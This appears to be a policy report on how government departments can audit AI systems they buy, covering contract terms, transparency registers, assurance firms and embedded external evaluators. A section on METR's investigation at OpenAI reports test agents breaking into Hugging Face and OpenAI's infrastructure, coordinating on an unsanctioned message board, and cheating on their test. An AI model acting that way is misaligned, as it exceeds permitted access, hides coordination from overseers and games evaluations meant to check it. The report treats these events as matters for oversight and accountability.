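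Suppose the letter sorter came from a small supplier that rents its language model from a larger company. A claimant complains that staff read her eviction letter three weeks late. The department has the letter and its label, and is accountable for the delay. The supplier has its test records, the instructions it wrote for the model and any data it used for further training. Only the larger company can confirm whether the model changed that week, and it has no contract with the department.

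In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argues that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. For the letter sorter, that might be the model company if an update caused the error, or the department if it had let the routine pile grow for three weeks. Investigators would need records from both to tell which.

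### What separate checks miss

Even if all these organisations supplied good test reports, the reports might not show whether the whole system works. Suppose the scanner reads 95% of letters correctly, the model sorts 92% of those correctly, and the mailroom software sends 98% of sorted letters to the right queue. Each component exceeds a 90% target, but if any of these errors misdirects a letter, only about 86% of letters (0.95 × 0.92 × 0.98) reach the right queue.

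Other faults arise only when two components interact. An update might change the model's scores from a 0–1 scale to a 0–100 scale while the mailroom software still treats anything above 0.5 as urgent. Nearly every letter would then be marked urgent, even though the model and the mailroom software would each pass their own tests.

Aerospace engineers have audited such connections since the 1960s. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for similar audits in AI. They screened 4,259 documents, nearly all from database searches in November 2024, and kept 58 that dealt with how the parts of a system work together, how it fits its surroundings or how it connects to other AI systems. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed a method instead of applying an existing one.

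The documents listed 33 qualities to assess, most often technical performance. Only three qualities were specific to integration, and few documents included any of them:

- **Compatibility (six documents):** whether connected parts work together. The change of scale would fail this check.
- **Completeness (five):** whether a process or an audit covers everything it should, such as the handwritten letters.
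- **Oversight (four):** whether somebody has clear authority to act on a problem, for instance by switching the sorter off.

Some researchers measured only a model and presented the result as the performance of the whole system. Only about a quarter of the documents described any involvement by outside suppliers, and model companies rarely worked with the firms that build on their models to trace problems from one company to the other. Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases, so they may have missed audits that companies carry out privately. Relevant work may also have been published since.

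The review also describes how Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Testing the model's accuracy could not have predicted the loss of access, but a contract could have required notice.

### Contract terms that would close the gap

A department has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. Five terms would give an assessor most of what the fact sheets and registers leave out:

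| Term | What the department should secure | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | Access to the supplier's test records for the department, its audit office and any assessor they appoint | The assessor sees only a FactSheet |
| Version notices | Warning before any change to the model, instructions or settings, with time to retest | The department relies on a test of version 3.2 while using version 3.4 |
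| Test access | A copy of the live configuration that accepts enough queries and returns scores as well as labels | The supplier runs every test and chooses the cases |
| Incident reports | Prompt notice of serious faults, including those that other customers find | Two departments discover the same fault months apart |
| Retention of records | Individual test results, logs and old versions, kept for as long as someone can appeal and handed over when the contract ends | Nobody can reconstruct a disputed decision |

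The supplier also needs these terms from the model company, because it cannot promise the department notice of updates that it does not receive itself. If it cannot get them, it could use dated model versions or choose a model company that offers better terms. The contract should also set deadlines and penalties. Davis and colleagues note that weak enforcement makes even the access rights in EU data protection law hard to use.

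Suppliers will charge for all this, and small ones may decide not to bid. A single department also has little influence over a company the size of Microsoft. Governments could deal with both problems by negotiating standard terms centrally and asking for less when the risk is low. A tool that summarises meetings might need only version notices, while one that can delay a benefit payment should have all five.

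### What procurement rules require

Canada's directive on automated decisions comes closest to an audit right, because its 2023 text lets the government have outsiders test proprietary software. US agencies must obtain model and system cards, which may report a benchmark score, but an assessor would need the individual results to check that score.

In 2025, a UK MP asked what transparency conditions apply when departments buy AI from private companies. Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) records that the minister, Ian Murray, pointed to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). According to another answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, the ATRS is a policy requirement, not a law. The government enforces it partly through spending controls, which apply when a team requests a budget for a relevant tool. The budget request is a good time to ask for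 evidence, but a department could publish a full record and still have a contract that does not allow outsiders to test the tool.

Other countries have similar gaps. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), a study of German registers, cites a 2024 comparison of five jurisdictions by Leslie and Selman. They found that no country yet had comprehensive, legally enforceable disclosure standards for public-sector AI.

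### Whether standard forms improve disclosure

Fixed options get more answers. In 2023, US agencies described their AI techniques in their own words, and 44.4% of entries named a technique. In 2025, they chose from a list, and the share rose to 99.3%. However, the option "classical machine learning" gives an assessor less information than some of the earlier answers, which named specific methods such as regression.

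Agencies can also answer more questions while disclosing less. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of required answers about demographic variables that agencies left blank fell from 57.6% to 34.5%, but the number of entries that named the variables also fell, from 65 to 36. Many agencies gave a general assurance instead.

Australian government bodies have had to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025, but according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), many of the statements are difficult to find or contain little useful information.

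None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison. The GovAI Coalition could run one by sending half its suppliers the present open question on performance and asking the other half for the version tested, the test date, the number of cases and the number of errors. The narrower questions would probably work better, because a missing result is more obvious in an empty box marked "errors" than in a paragraph about quality.

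### Thin records and poor testing

None of the three studies tested a system, so their findings concern what was disclosed, not how well the systems work. A supplier with a nearly empty FactSheet may have tested its product on thousands of cases, then followed its lawyers' advice to publish nothing. IRS staff told inspectors about data checks they had no written procedures for. A full record can be just as misleading. A supplier might report 96% accuracy on 5,000 cases, with the date and exact version, but have taken all the cases from its own training data.

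Researchers could test whether well-documented systems make fewer mistakes by running the same tests on similar systems, some with full records and some with thin ones. If they do, buyers could treat disclosure as a rough sign of quality. A buyer who has to decide sooner can pick one figure from the FactSheet and ask for the file of individual results behind it.

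## What is known about assessors' competence and independence

A department that obtains a file of individual results still needs someone who can check it. If its own staff cannot, it will probably hire an outside firm, with little information to guide its choice. Researchers have counted assurance firms, interviewed auditors and catalogued their tools, but they have produced much less evidence on how often assessors reach the right conclusion.

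### The UK market and its skills

In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT valued the output of the UK's AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024. It thought the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, which would require growth of about 30% a year. An estimated 12,500 people work in the sector. DSIT counts over 524 companies in the roadmap's foreword but 161 UK-based assurance firms in a later passage, and does not reconcile the two numbers. Third-party firms, which a department could hire to assess an AI system, make up a fairly small part of the market.

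DSIT acknowledges that the quality of what AI assurance companies sell is unclear. Some certificates in AI assurance skills existed in 2025, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service. DSIT also cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, studied what AI auditors need to know. Auditors in every role need knowledge of risks, regulation, ethics and the sector in which the system works. Governance auditors also need skills such as leadership and strategy, and technical auditors need a deeper understanding of complex models. A statistician auditing the letter sorter could calculate how much of the four-point gap might be due to chance but miss that a three-week backlog can lead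 to a claimant losing their home. A benefits lawyer would see that danger but might accept the odd 98% pass rate. A department should therefore ask who will be on the team, not just whether the firm has an AI auditor.

Firms mostly train their auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. As a result, what an "AI auditor" has been taught can vary from one employer to another.

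The consortium DSIT planned would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assessors need. Certification or registration of professionals could follow, perhaps starting with auditors. DSIT also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with applications due to open in spring 2026. The fund is for new ways to assess highly capable AI, so it would do little directly for a department that needs someone to check a system that sorts letters. An earlier DSIT competition was closer to that need. Four teams shared over £500,000 and published methods for auditing bias in health care, recruitment, finance and higher education.

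Even if the consortium delivers everything on time, a department cannot tell from a voluntary code and a list of skills whether a particular assessor has those skills, so someone has to test for them.

### What audit practitioners reported

Auditors lacked some kinds of tools and good data, as well as training, when Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*. The interviewees worked at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, charities and newsrooms. They had plenty of tools for evaluating systems and managing standards, but far fewer for discovering harms, communicating results or pressing for changes after an audit. Many adapted existing tools or built their own. They also struggled to get good data that nobody had tampered with.

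The researchers found interviewees through their own networks and referrals, and conducted 22 of the 27 interviews in North America. They stopped adding tools in September 2023, so the catalogue mainly covers the period before AI agents became common.

Ojewale and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 152 auditors by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, in which 62% used existing tools, such as fairness software, but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. Two auditors could run the same software on the letter sorter and disagree because only one of them asked about the handwritten letters. More recent evidence is limited but consistent with this. Some of the six experts whom Kim and colleagues interviewed expected different assessors to reach inconsistent results.

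None of this research measured whether auditors were right. A more direct test would give several firms the same evidence package with known faults planted in it. The package might describe a version no longer in service, leave out 200 letters and include some training letters in the test set. Organisers could then count how many of these faults each firm found and how many nonexistent ones it reported. Liu and Yang did something similar with a language model as the auditor, and testing laboratories routinely compare their results on identical samples. Such a test would probably be worth the cost for a government that expects to buy many audits.

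### Certifying people, procedures and firms

DSIT considered several ways to help customers recognise a competent assessor:

| Method | What someone checks | What a department would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register individuals | A person's skills, knowledge or experience | The person reviewing the letter sorter meets a professional standard | It depends on courses and qualifications that are still scarce |
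| Certify procedures | One method, such as a bias audit | The firm carries out that test consistently | It is slow and costly, and can fix a method in place too early |
| Accredit firms | An organisation's competence, impartiality and consistency | The firm is fit to do a defined kind of work | There are few standards to accredit firms against |

DSIT preferred to start with individuals. Its model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards of competence for several specialisms within one profession. BCS, the professional body for IT, has called for registration of AI assurance professionals. But DSIT thought it might be premature to set up a regulated body, because nobody had agreed on the profession's boundaries.

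Certified procedures would make audits easier to compare. The British Standards Institution already offers a service that tests algorithms, models and datasets, and uses an international standard to measure bias the same way each time. But assurance firms often combine several procedures to suit the client, and a certificate for the bias test would not show that the assessor had chosen the right letters to test. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for security products, it took six months to a year on average, according to a 2021 survey, and the cost put many firms off.

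DSIT's order makes sense for building skills but does less to protect independence, because a well-qualified auditor may still work for a firm that wants to keep the client. Accreditation at least involves checking the firm's impartiality, so a department would ideally look for a qualified auditor from an accredited firm.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 certificates cover

A supplier may answer questions about its AI by producing a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage AI. The organisation has to assess the risks and effects of its AI, set objectives, check its own work and correct problems. An auditor from a certification body examines whether it does so, within the scope defined in the certificate.

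ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for how certification bodies audit AI management systems and for the competence of their auditors. An accreditation service such as UKAS can then check the certification bodies. In September 2025, DSIT reported that UKAS was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

Several organisations have therefore checked one another by the time a supplier shows its certificate to a department, but none had to measure how many urgent letters the sorter misses. The auditor may read some test reports to see whether the supplier follows its own testing procedure. If that procedure allows a 9% false negative rate for disabled claimants, the supplier can follow it and keep the certificate.

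The certificate is still useful because a supplier with a working management system is more likely to have the version records, approvals and risk assessments that an assessor will request. TIGTA found that four of five IRS projects had no testing documents, and a management-system audit ought to catch that kind of gap. The department should check that the certificate's scope includes the product it is buying and that the certification body is accredited for this standard. It should also check what faults the last audit found.

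### Payment and other conflicts of interest

A firm that reports badly on the letter sorter may not get next year's contract. The usual safeguard is that accredited certification bodies may not advise a client on the management system they certify, but the client still pays their fee. A department could reduce the pressure by having its audit committee, rather than the project team, appoint the assessor, and by agreeing a fee for several years that does not depend on the result.

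Some organisations that evaluate AI companies do not accept payment from them for independent assessments. One is METR, a US non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can afford to decline these fees.

Evaluators can depend on a company in other ways. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

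The last objection is the most serious because an evaluator can disclose friendships and recruit more staff, but it cannot make a voluntary arrangement binding on the company.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces METR's summary of the investigators' report.

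The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned for two, but invited them back twice when the data proved too limited. The investigation focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, notes in his own post of the same name that OpenAI had defined that period. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information.

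The assessment did not cover some important matters, including earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation, and its plans to fix the problems.

The investigators still found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on their test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. According to METR's summary, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the removals the report points out.

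In this case the narrow scope probably did more damage than the power to redact. Investigators have seen the evidence a company removes from a report and can take it into account, but they cannot do that with evidence from a week they never examined.

The terms were even stricter two months earlier, in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post.

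### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, both companies promised to let evaluators work inside them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this. Outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release, but the agents in the incident caused trouble long before that point. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider cannot test by querying a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has an interest in the argument because it wants to do this work, but the incident supports the argument.

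Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". A Ukrainian news article, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), reports that the arrangement gives six researchers company laptops and office space. Anthropic compares the researchers to the examiners that regulators place in large banks.

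In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms that two of them have published are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| Arrangement | Access | What the company may redact | Other terms for publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk staff use | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto; METR can say whether a redaction was justified |
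| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems; discussions with approved employees | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

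In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it pays for computing but not for the assessment. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. The unredacted report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes but is part of the organisation under assessment.

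Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly is an essential part of the agreement. METR has somewhat more freedom over its first assessment at OpenAI. OpenAI selects a training run and METR sets its own priorities within it, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

It is doubtful that Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, counts as independent. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares the work to a contractor's and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

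OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, already included time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. If assessors find that a model behaves badly in ordinary use, customers have a strong interest in knowing sooner, so any delay should have a fixed limit.

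In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that OpenAI's arrangement with assessors fell far short of the employee-like access chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that assessors could not read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

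The companies have reason to worry about the security of secrets they share with evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator holding a company's secrets would be a more attractive target.

### Whether embedded evaluators can disagree in public

The first reports from inside Anthropic are mixed evidence on assessors' independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted only to please the company would probably have left that out, so Gyges's "No" looks too absolute.

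On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence it could not discuss. It described Anthropic's right to redact as covering "any non-public information", which is much broader than the categories in Anthropic's October announcement. The two descriptions may refer to different agreements, so readers should check which one governs a report before relying on it.

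Readers accept a financial auditor's opinion without seeing the client's invoices because the methods are well established. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI safety has no such methods yet. She says that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Outsiders need to see the evidence to judge the method as well as the result, so heavy redaction is a bigger problem here than in a financial audit.

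The assessments are useful to a department that rents one of these models, but only indirectly. They cover matters such as deception during training and the company's ability to detect it, which could be important if the department plans to use an agent, but they will not show how the model sorts letters about evictions. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter less to the department than to the general public, because the department cannot rent those models.

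### National audit offices

A national audit office's powers and funding do not depend on the goodwill of the body it audits. The audited department can correct facts in a draft, but it cannot select the auditors, limit how many questions they ask or end the audit because it dislikes a finding.

The office often lacks people who could make full use of those powers. The skills that DSIT's research lists are expensive, and Genaro-Moya and colleagues note that few AI graduates enter government. The office's powers may also cover only the department, so it would normally need OpenAI's agreement to investigate a fault in an OpenAI model that the department rents.

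An audit office could hire specialists for a test, as the Home Office did when it commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test face recognition. The audit office would set the scope and decide when to publish, so the specialists would not depend on the audited department for either. Several audit offices could also share a technical team, since they have already written a catalogue together.

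Each office would still need someone on its own staff who could tell whether the specialists had done the job properly. One or two such people might be enough for a small office.
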